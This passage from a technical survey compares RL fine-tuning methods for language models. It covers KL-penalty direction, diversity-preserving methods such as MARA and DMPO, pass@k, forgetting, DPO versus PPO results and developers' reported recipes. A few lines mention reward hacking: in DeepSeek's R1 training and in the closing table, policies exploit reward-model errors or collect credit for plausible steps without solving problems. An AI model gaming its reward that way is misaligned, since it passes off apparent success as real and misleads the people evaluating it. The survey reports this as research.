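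With unequal rewards, the direction of the KL penalty matters more than their emphasis on other factors suggests. For the two poems at β = 0.01, the probability ratio is about 20 to 1 with KL(π_ref ‖ π), compared with 22,000 to 1 with the usual penalty. But the extra variety is not always desirable. In the A, B, C example at β = 0.1, the optimal probabilities with KL(π_ref ‖ π) are 0.03, 0.03 and 0.94, so the policy produces A, which has no reward, as often as B.

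The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" apply only when the policy can't match the target. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is flexible enough to cover several peaks under either direction of KL divergence. But a real policy has limited capacity and a short training run, so the direction may still affect which answers it loses.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, nevertheless attribute the loss of variety in GRPO to the reverse KL. In their derivation, GRPO's target is a single best answer because it has no entropy bonus (a reward for spreading probability across answers). Minimising the forward KL to that target would give an equally narrow policy, so the derivation is better evidence that the loss comes from the narrow target than from the direction of the KL.

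Li and colleagues' method, DMPO, computes a target distribution over each group of sampled answers, proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the reward and α is a temperature. It then adds a penalty to GRPO for the squared difference between this target and the policy's relative probabilities for those answers, which it calculates from the average log-probability per token. They use squared error because the gradient of the forward KL can explode when the policy gives a good answer almost no probability.

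DMPO was tested on problems such as planning a short route through many cities, where many solutions are valid but few are near the best. Its quality score was 43.9% on text problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems with images, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. Accuracy in mathematics improved by 2.0%. DMPO found better solutions in these tests, but the results don't isolate the effect of the KL direction, because DMPO also changes the target.

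### Rewarding rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which changes the target directly. In each batch, it takes the answers whose reward is above a threshold and chooses as the anchor z the one most likely under the reference. Every answer y above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

The extra reward cancels the reference policy's preference among these answers, so the target gives them all equal probability. If the reference gives two right answers probabilities of 0.50 and 0.005, the rarer one needs an extra reward of β log 100, which is only 0.046 at β = 0.01. When the task was to choose 1 or 2, many runs with MARA gave the two numbers nearly equally often and still earned almost full reward.

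GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model. They tested it on prompts that invite varied answers, sampling ten answers per prompt and scoring them with a different reward model. RLOO, one of their baselines, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group.

| | Test reward | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Kinds of answer in ten |
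|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA with KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA with KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

Whether training reduced variety depends on the measure. After GRPO or RLOO, the answers used more varied word sequences but were closer in meaning, and the number of kinds of answer hardly changed. MARA did not restore the variety of meaning, though its second version gave 0.7 more kinds of answer than RLOO, roughly twice the standard error of the difference.

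The results were similar for a model that designs drug molecules. On one task, MARA found 6,834 different molecules above a reward of 0.80, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. But when only molecules with very different structures were counted, MARA found 59, compared with 67 for the standard method. The project's web page describes MARA as improving diversity with no loss in quality, which is too general a summary of these results.

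One likely reason is that MARA equalises the probabilities of individual outputs, not of kinds of output. A right answer can have a few short wordings and vastly more long, strange ones. A policy that matched the MARA target exactly would give each wording equal probability, so most of its samples would be strange. Preference matching had a similar problem when its bonus applied to all texts. In practice, a policy trained with MARA starts near the reference and learns only from answers it samples, so it never gets close to that target.

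### Rewarding rare outcomes

Inverse probability scaling, proposed by Sinha and colleagues as a remedy, equalises how often outcomes occur, rather than texts. It divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. If 12 of 16 answers are "1" and four are "2", and all earn a reward of 1, the scaled rewards are 1.33 and 4. Training then subtracts the group's average scaled reward of 2, which makes the answer "2" more likely and "1" less likely until they are equally common.

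In general, the optimal policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. The average gradient equals the gradient of Σ r(o) log p(o), where o is an outcome, so the method in effect minimises the forward KL from a distribution proportional to the rewards. In the A, B, C example, this distribution is 0, 1/3 and 2/3. It depends on the zero point of the rewards, so adding 1 to every reward would change it to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, whereas π* would stay the same.

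The table shows the ratio between the two right answers under different training rules, starting from 100 to 1. The entropy-bonus row uses GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for the optimum with both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus.

| Training rule | Ratio of the common answer to the rare one |
|---|---|
| Either KL penalty, at the optimum | 100 to 1 |
| Reward alone, when the policy is right 99% of the time | Nearly 1,000 to 1 |
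| Usual KL penalty and an equally strong entropy bonus, at the optimum | 10 to 1 |
| MARA, at the optimum | 1 to 1 |
| Inverse probability scaling, at the optimum | 1 to 1 |

Sinha and colleagues compared inverse probability scaling with GRPO and with FlowRL, a 2025 method that learns an estimate of the normalising constant Z for each prompt to match a target proportional to exponentiated reward. The policy moved through a two-dimensional grid with four equally high reward peaks. GRPO and FlowRL both settled mostly on one peak, while inverse probability scaling found all four, and its distance from the reward-proportional distribution was about a tenth of theirs. In four dimensions, its distance was only 29% smaller than theirs.

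The distance favours inverse probability scaling, because only that method targets reward-proportional sampling. But missing three of four equal peaks is still a failure for FlowRL, since its target weights them equally. Li and colleagues attribute this to FlowRL's use of the reverse KL. Too little sampling of the other peaks would explain the result equally well, so a broad target alone is not enough.

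Inverse probability scaling requires a developer to decide which answers count as the same outcome. For a mathematics question with one right number, every correct solution has the same outcome, so the method does nothing to preserve different ways of solving it.

### Losing ways to solve a problem

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, link the loss of solution methods to sudden drops in accuracy late in training. They saw these drops in Qwen and Phi models across five training recipes, two of which included a divergence penalty. They define a strategy as a group of solutions whose probabilities training tends to raise or lower together. On MATH-500, these strategies broadly matched the solution methods that another language model identified.

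Under certain conditions, GRPO and two related methods provably concentrate on one strategy per problem, and a fixed KL penalty can't prevent this if the gap between the two highest strategy rewards is large enough relative to β. Suppose two strategies are equally common and succeed 80% and 75% of the time. If training only shifts probability between them, the optimal odds at β = 0.01 are e⁵, or 148 to 1. But π* also raises the success rate within each strategy, as it did after steps L and R, so its odds are only 80 to 75. The penalty therefore fails in this example because training is slow to improve the weaker strategy, even though π* keeps both strategies common.

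Huang and colleagues also argue that accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies, so concentration eventually causes a collapse. This part is less convincing, because a policy with one reliable method for each problem would be concentrated and accurate. Losing alternatives does more harm when the surviving method is unreliable or doesn't transfer to new problems.

Mesh Learning addresses the loss of variety directly in sampling. Another language model, the coach, suggests several methods for each training problem, and the policy tries each in a separate group of answers. An extra penalty keeps one method from pulling ahead of the others. Across five tests, Mesh Learning scored up to 13.4 percentage points higher than the baselines for Qwen and up to 11.5 points higher for Phi. Some of this gain may come from the coach's ideas rather than from variety.

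### Whether training adds abilities

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on verifiable rewards did better than their base models when given few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them when given many. They concluded that training mostly made the base model's existing solutions more frequent and did not add new ones. *SAGE* (2026) likewise describes a growing body of evidence that this kind of training sharpens existing behaviour.

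A test with one easy and one hard problem shows how the curves can cross.

| | p, easy problem | p, hard problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.01 | 26% | 96% |
| Trained model | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 48% | 51% |
| π* at β = 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.996 | 99.8% | 100% |

The trained model does better on one attempt because it has improved on the easy problem, but it has almost lost the ability to solve the hard one. π* multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β) on every problem, so its pass@k is at least as high as the reference's at every k. A fall in pass@k therefore comes from training missing the target on some problems, not from the target being narrow. This probably happens because right answers to those problems rarely appeared in the samples, while updates for easier problems changed the shared weights.

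"New ability" is also hard to define, because a language model gives every text a nonzero probability. If the base model would find a proof once in a billion attempts and the trained model finds it half the time, most people would call that a new ability, although in the formula only the frequency has changed.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) compares training on a task reward with distribution sharpening, which makes a model's likely answers more likely without checking them. It reports that, for models with 3 billion parameters, sharpening during generation could compete with training on the task reward, but reinforcement learning towards a sharpened distribution was highly unstable. The first result supports the view that some of the improvement comes from abilities the base model already had.

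But sharpening and reward training should differ when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.3 and a single wrong answer has 0.7. Sharpening by raising both to the fourth power and rescaling reduces the right answer's probability to 3%, while π* at β = 0.25 gives it 96%.

The rise in pass@16 that Yao and colleagues measured after GRPO training is also evidence against the view that training only sharpens the model's existing distribution, although the starting model could still overtake the trained one at larger k. But guessing can also raise pass@k when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing gives a pass@256 of 23%.

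Weakening the KL penalty is a common response to falling pass@k. According to *SAGE*, this can improve pass@k, but it often destabilises training or lowers pass@1. Weakening the penalty also leaves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers unchanged in the target distribution, so a higher pass@k does not necessarily mean more varied correct solutions.

### Forgetting earlier abilities

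A model that learns a new task can become worse at old ones, which researchers call forgetting. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when both reached similar performance on the new task. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task.

A possible reason is that policies that are always right can differ in how far they are from the reference. The filtered model is the closest. If the reference is right half the time, the filtered model's KL from it is log 2, or 0.69. Supervised fine-tuning can instead teach the model to always give one right answer that the reference gives 0.5% of the time. The KL is then log 200, or 5.3, and the model is no more accurate than the filtered model.

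Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a policy that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. Let w be the share of the old behaviour. If the two don't overlap and the policy already reproduces each correctly, the forward KL from data containing only the new behaviour is

log( 1 / (1 − w) )

The supervised fine-tuning objective is 0.69 when the old behaviour's share of the policy, w, is 0.5, and zero when w = 0, so minimising it removes the old behaviour completely. The reinforcement learning objective is the reverse KL to a target that keeps a share α of the old behaviour. It is lowest at w = α, so the policy keeps that share.

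This comparison changes both the target and the direction of the KL. The paper's formulas show that the forward KL to the mixed target also has its minimum at w = α. In this model, supervised fine-tuning loses the old behaviour because its data leave that behaviour out. If a share λ of the data is old examples, the trained policy keeps the old behaviour at exactly that share. Reinforcement learning can also lose the old behaviour if its reward favours the new one. If the reference policy produces both equally often and the reward for the new one is higher by 1, π* at β = 0.1 produces the old one only once in about 22,000 answers.

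Old examples help reinforcement learning in a different way. When an old behaviour makes up 1% of the policy's outputs, a batch of 64 samples contains none of it 53% of the time, so the policy may lose the behaviour by chance. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that adding old examples with suitable weights prevents this loss without changing the optimum.

Their model places both behaviours in a single distribution, but a real model's old abilities usually appear on different prompts. A KL penalty on mathematics prompts does not directly restrain how the model translates French. The finding by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests that drift on the training prompts still predicts such losses.

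A developer can limit that drift by setting a target for the KL instead of fixing β. Lambert notes that the first RLHF work on language models did this with a feedback rule that raised β when the KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below. Each adjustment changed β by at most 2%. With a target of 10 and a measured KL of 15, the rule would raise β by the full 2% and repeat the increase until the KL fell back towards the target.

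## Head-to-head comparisons and current practice

RLHF usually beats DPO in experiments that train the same model with each method, but the margin ranges from less than a point to a complete failure of DPO. The margin depends on where DPO's comparisons came from, how carefully the experimenters tuned each method and which model they started with.

### The contests of 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared PPO with ordinary DPO and with iterative DPO, which collects new answers from the latest policy between rounds of training. For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and scored the results with a reward model not used in training. PPO scored 0.72, iterative DPO 0.68 and DPO 0.61. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with ties in the other 28%.

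The gap was much wider in competitive programming, where test cases showed whether a program was right. The table gives the share of problems Code Llama 34B solved, with five attempts at each APPS problem. For CodeContest, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests.

| | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
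| DPO | – | – | 0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

On CodeContest, ordinary DPO used correct and incorrect programs from the dataset rather than the model's own attempts. The trained model wrote meaningless snippets and scored zero. Gopalan and colleagues showed that DPO can make a model perform worse than it did before training, even with clean data, but a score of zero suggests a more severe failure, perhaps likelihood displacement.

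PPO outperformed DPO only after careful tuning. With a batch size of 64, it solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, far fewer than iterative DPO or the model before training. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, using a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy raised it to 44.4%. Because the reference policy moved, the best run had no fixed target distribution π*, so the comparison does not show which method gets closer to the target they share in theory.

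DPO was also sensitive to its starting point. On a safety dataset, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on general instructions gave safe answers 55.4% of the time after DPO and 99.5% after PPO. First fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers raised DPO's safe-answer rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 95.8%, and iterative DPO reached 99.9%. However, all the DPO models were much less helpful than the PPO model in the final comparison.

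Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. They trained Tülu 2 13B with each method on the same labelled comparisons from five preference datasets, then tested the models on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It did better in coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse in truthfulness (by 2.5).

The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets. PPO used more compute than DPO because it trained a reward model and a critic and generated new answers. Replacing PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average score only from 62.2 to 62.8. Using the larger reward model to pick the best of 16 answers added 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one, but most of that advantage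 did not carry over to the trained policy.

According to Ivison and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found that sampling from the current policy and lowering the probability of bad answers help most when the best answers are far from what the starting model usually writes. If the starting model already writes good answers often, a fixed dataset probably contains enough of them.

### Later contests

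*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms on Qwen2.5 models with shared code and a single learning rate. At 1.5 billion parameters, an online method based on GRPO solved 58.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 49.1% for DPO. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO scored slightly higher than the online method (34.0% compared with 32.5%). Li did not run the online method on the larger models, so its lead at 1.5 billion may not hold there.

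Rankings among the offline methods changed with model size. SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference policy, scored lowest of them at 1.5 billion parameters (38.7%) but highest at 7 billion (85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO). Li also trained 20 versions of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, five times each. None was significantly better than the original after correction for the number of tests.

Some of the GSM8K differences may reflect formatting more than reasoning. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% when the grader accepted answers in any format, but 10.7% when it required a specific format. Five methods whose scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K scored within 0.54 points of one another on the harder MATH test. The methods also may not have been equally well tuned, because they all used the same learning rate, and a rate that suits one loss can be too low for another.

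Changing the starting model can reverse the result of a comparison. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO with a baseline called direct reward, using each to train Qwen and Gemma models on HH-RLHF. The table shows how often each trained model beat the instruction-tuned model it started from, excluding ties.

| Starting model | Method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
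| Original | DPO | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Original | Direct reward | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Direct reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |

With Qwen, DPO went from clearly behind to clearly ahead. Most of that improvement came from the fine-tuning, which reached 79.0% on its own. With Gemma, direct reward led from both starting points. Both methods were compared with a common opponent, and they might rank differently if a judge compared their answers directly.

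### What changes between DPO and PPO

Offline DPO and PPO differ in the source of the answers, the form of the reward and the update rule, so comparing them directly mixes the effects of all three. Online DPO helps to separate these effects.

| | Answers | Reward | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Fixed | Implicit | Contrastive |
| Online DPO | Fresh | Explicit when choosing pairs, implicit in the loss | Contrastive |
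| PPO and GRPO | Fresh | Explicit | Reward-weighted |

A contrastive update, such as DPO's, raises the probability of one answer relative to another, while a reward-weighted update, such as GRPO's, raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its advantage. If GRPO samples one right and one wrong answer, their advantages are +1 and −1, so it also raises one and lowers the other. The main difference is that DPO's update shrinks as the policy learns the pair, whereas GRPO applies the same advantages whenever it samples such a pair.

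In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of answers generated by a copy of the policy. They updated the copy every s training steps, and varied s to change how up to date the answers were with the policy. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when the copy is never updated. In every run, an automatic check labelled the mathematics answers and an existing reward model labelled the chat answers.

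| | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

Fresh answers added 5 points on Math500 and 30 on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions. In mathematics, updating the copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, giving 58.9%, but for chat the same interval made training unstable.

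The update rule mattered much less. Online DPO beat GRPO on AlpacaEval, lost to it on Arena-Hard, and nearly tied with it in mathematics. When Lanchantin and colleagues added the two losses together, reward did not change substantially. These results cast doubt on Li's view that GRPO's lead over DPO at 1.5 billion parameters partly contradicts a 2025 proof by Wu and colleagues that the two are theoretically equivalent. In that comparison, GRPO trained on fresh answers and DPO on fixed pairs, which could explain the lead by itself.

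These runs don't show how close each method came to a common π*. In some of the DPO runs, the reference policy was updated along with the copy of the model that generated the answers. In online training on mathematics, keeping the reference policy fixed increased the risk that answers would become very short and accuracy would fall.

Iterative DPO's poor results in programming are harder to explain, since it also used the model's own answers. However, it sampled only five programs per problem, and if all five were wrong, it took the preferred answer from the dataset. Many of the preferred programs for hard problems therefore still came from the dataset rather than the model.

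### Why would a reward model help?

Online training has an obvious advantage when an automatic check labels the new answers, because each check adds information that the fixed dataset lacks. It is less clear why RLHF should do better than DPO when its reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a puzzle. A reward model's information about people's preferences comes entirely from the comparisons, so sampling new answers and labelling them with the reward model adds no new human judgements. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. The paper also proves that the two routes lead to the same policy under idealised conditions like those described earlier.

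Their experiments nevertheless found that online training consistently beat offline training. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss, the same settings and the same number of gradient steps for both versions. The offline version trained directly on the human comparisons. The online version first fitted a reward model to those comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint. It then sampled 25 summaries per post and trained on the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked summaries as a pair. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the comparisons or only a fraction of them. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

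Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations.

- Online methods may be better at keeping the policy close to the reference. But both versions used the same penalty, and the gap remained.
- Extra samples may make the optimisation easier, even if they contain no new information. But nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the win rate.
- Reward models may make better use of answers from many different sources. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a new dataset from the fine-tuned model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. A round of online training after offline DPO still helped.
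- Reward models may generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues found that they did, but they were also better on familiar ones, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

The third test also found that online training from the starting model did no better than offline DPO when the fixed pairs came from that same model. Online training had outperformed offline DPO in the original experiment, where the pairs came from a mixture of other policies. This favours a simpler explanation for part of the original gap, which probably came from which policies had generated the dataset's answers, as it did in the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues.

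The fourth test involves no policy training, so it isolates the form of the reward. Swamy and colleagues fitted an ordinary reward model, a policy's summed log-probabilities and DPO's implicit reward to the same comparisons. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences best and DPO's implicit reward worst. The ranking was the same for picking the best summary, given enough candidates.

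Swamy and colleagues conclude that judging an answer is often simpler to learn than producing one. A network trained by gradient descent tends to find a simple rule if one fits the data, even when it could represent far more complicated ones. The reward model can therefore learn a simple rule for judging from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches all the policies the network can express.

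The theory of Shi and colleagues, described earlier, leads to a similar conclusion. Judging does seem to be simple, at least for summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

If online training helps because judging an output is easier than producing one, it should stop helping when judging is no easier. In one of two such tasks that Swamy and colleagues tried, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. But there are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and the coverage explanation predicts the same result.

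The other task used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. To score summaries perfectly, a reward model would have to contain the human summary for every post, and a policy with the same information could copy it out. Online training brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly. This fits the prediction, but a reward model without that information may also score summaries poorly, and training on inaccurate labels is unlikely to help.

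The two tests make this explanation plausible but don't rule out the others. If this explanation is correct, the gap should also disappear with unlimited comparisons and widen on long tasks that require planning. These experiments don't directly test either prediction.

### What developers report

DPO was the usual way of training open models on preferences in 2023 and early 2024. Ivison and colleagues list Zephyr, Mixtral-Instruct and Tülu 2 among the models that used it. Later recipes rely much more on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The table summarises what five developers described in their 2025 technical reports.

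| Model | Order of training after pretraining | Rewards where no automatic check exists |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning on a small set of examples; RL on checked answers; fine-tuning on selected outputs; RL on mixed tasks | Preference reward models |
| Qwen3, largest models | Fine-tuning on long reasoning; RL on checked answers; fine-tuning with and without visible reasoning; RL on general tasks | Preference reward model and model judges |
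| Kimi K2 | Fine-tuning; RL on checked and open-ended tasks together | The model's own comparisons, guided by written criteria |
| GLM-4.5 | Separate experts for reasoning, agent tasks and chat, which then teach a single model | Human and AI feedback |
| Olmo 3 Think | Fine-tuning; DPO; RL mainly on checked answers | A language model as judge |

Of the five, only Olmo 3 has a separate DPO stage. Each of its preference pairs contains an answer from a large Qwen3 model and one from a much smaller Qwen3 model. The models' relative size determines which answer is labelled as preferred, without a human rater. The DPO stage prepares the model for the reinforcement learning stage that follows.

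Developers use verifiable rewards mainly for mathematics, code and instructions that a program can check, and preference rewards for helpfulness, style and safety. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the policy to exploit the reward model.

Training on several kinds of task together, or in a well-chosen order, can keep training on one task from erasing gains on another. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO on mathematics raised the Math500 score from 47.4% to 58.7%, but training that model on chat afterwards lowered it to 33.3%. Training on chat first and mathematics second gave 54.7%. Mixing both kinds of prompt from the start gave 57.3% and a much better chat score than the original model's.

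These recipes make little use of rewards for individual reasoning steps. DeepSeek left PRMs out of R1 for the reasons given earlier. Its DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, uses a learned judge of reasoning because a proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. The judge gives the whole proof a single grade, so the reward is still an outcome reward in form, though it depends on the steps.

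The recipes for GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models omit the KL penalty in the textbook objective, so the formula for π* does not describe the optimum of their reinforcement learning stages.

Closed laboratories disclose much less. Xu and colleagues describe the original ChatGPT and Claude as products of reward models and PPO, but those systems date from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally confirm that they use reinforcement learning and human feedback, but they do not publish complete recipes covering the loss functions, KL coefficients, reward models, data mixture and order of stages. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a current closed model went through a DPO stage or was trained on step scores.

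### Costs and a summary

The methods differ in compute mainly because some have to generate answers during training. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 sequential passes through the network, while computing the probability of an existing answer takes one, because all the tokens are already there. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) ranks PPO as the most compute-intensive of the three common algorithms. GRPO doesn't use a critic but still has to generate answers. Offline DPO needs neither a critic nor newly generated answers, and uses about as much compute as supervised fine-tuning.

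The methods need different numbers of models. PPO uses a policy, a critic, a reward model and a reference policy. According to *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO needs only the policy and the reference when an automatic check supplies the reward. Offline DPO uses the same two. Online DPO has to generate answers during training, but it trains on only two per prompt. A semi-online version can generate many batches in parallel before updating the copy of the policy that produces them.

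This makes a fair comparison difficult. Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods based on a reward model should use the same reward model, prompts and generation budget. Offline DPO has no generation budget to match, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute might do better to use the compute it saves on a larger model or more preference comparisons. The experiments above did not test that option.

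| | RLHF | DPO | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the target | A learned or checked reward, the reference policy and β | The same formula, with the reward implied by the comparisons | None of its own; its scores can change the target of the method that uses them |
| Data needed | Comparisons or an automatic check, plus prompts for fresh answers | Pairs of answers, preferably typical of the starting model | Step labels from people, sampled endings with an answer key, or checked outcomes |
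| Cost | High: repeated generation and up to four models | Low: no generation and two models | Labels or many sampled endings, plus another model to run |
| Typical failure | The policy exploits errors in the reward | Probability moves to answers outside the pairs, or the policy memorises single labels | The policy collects rewards for plausible steps without solving the problem |
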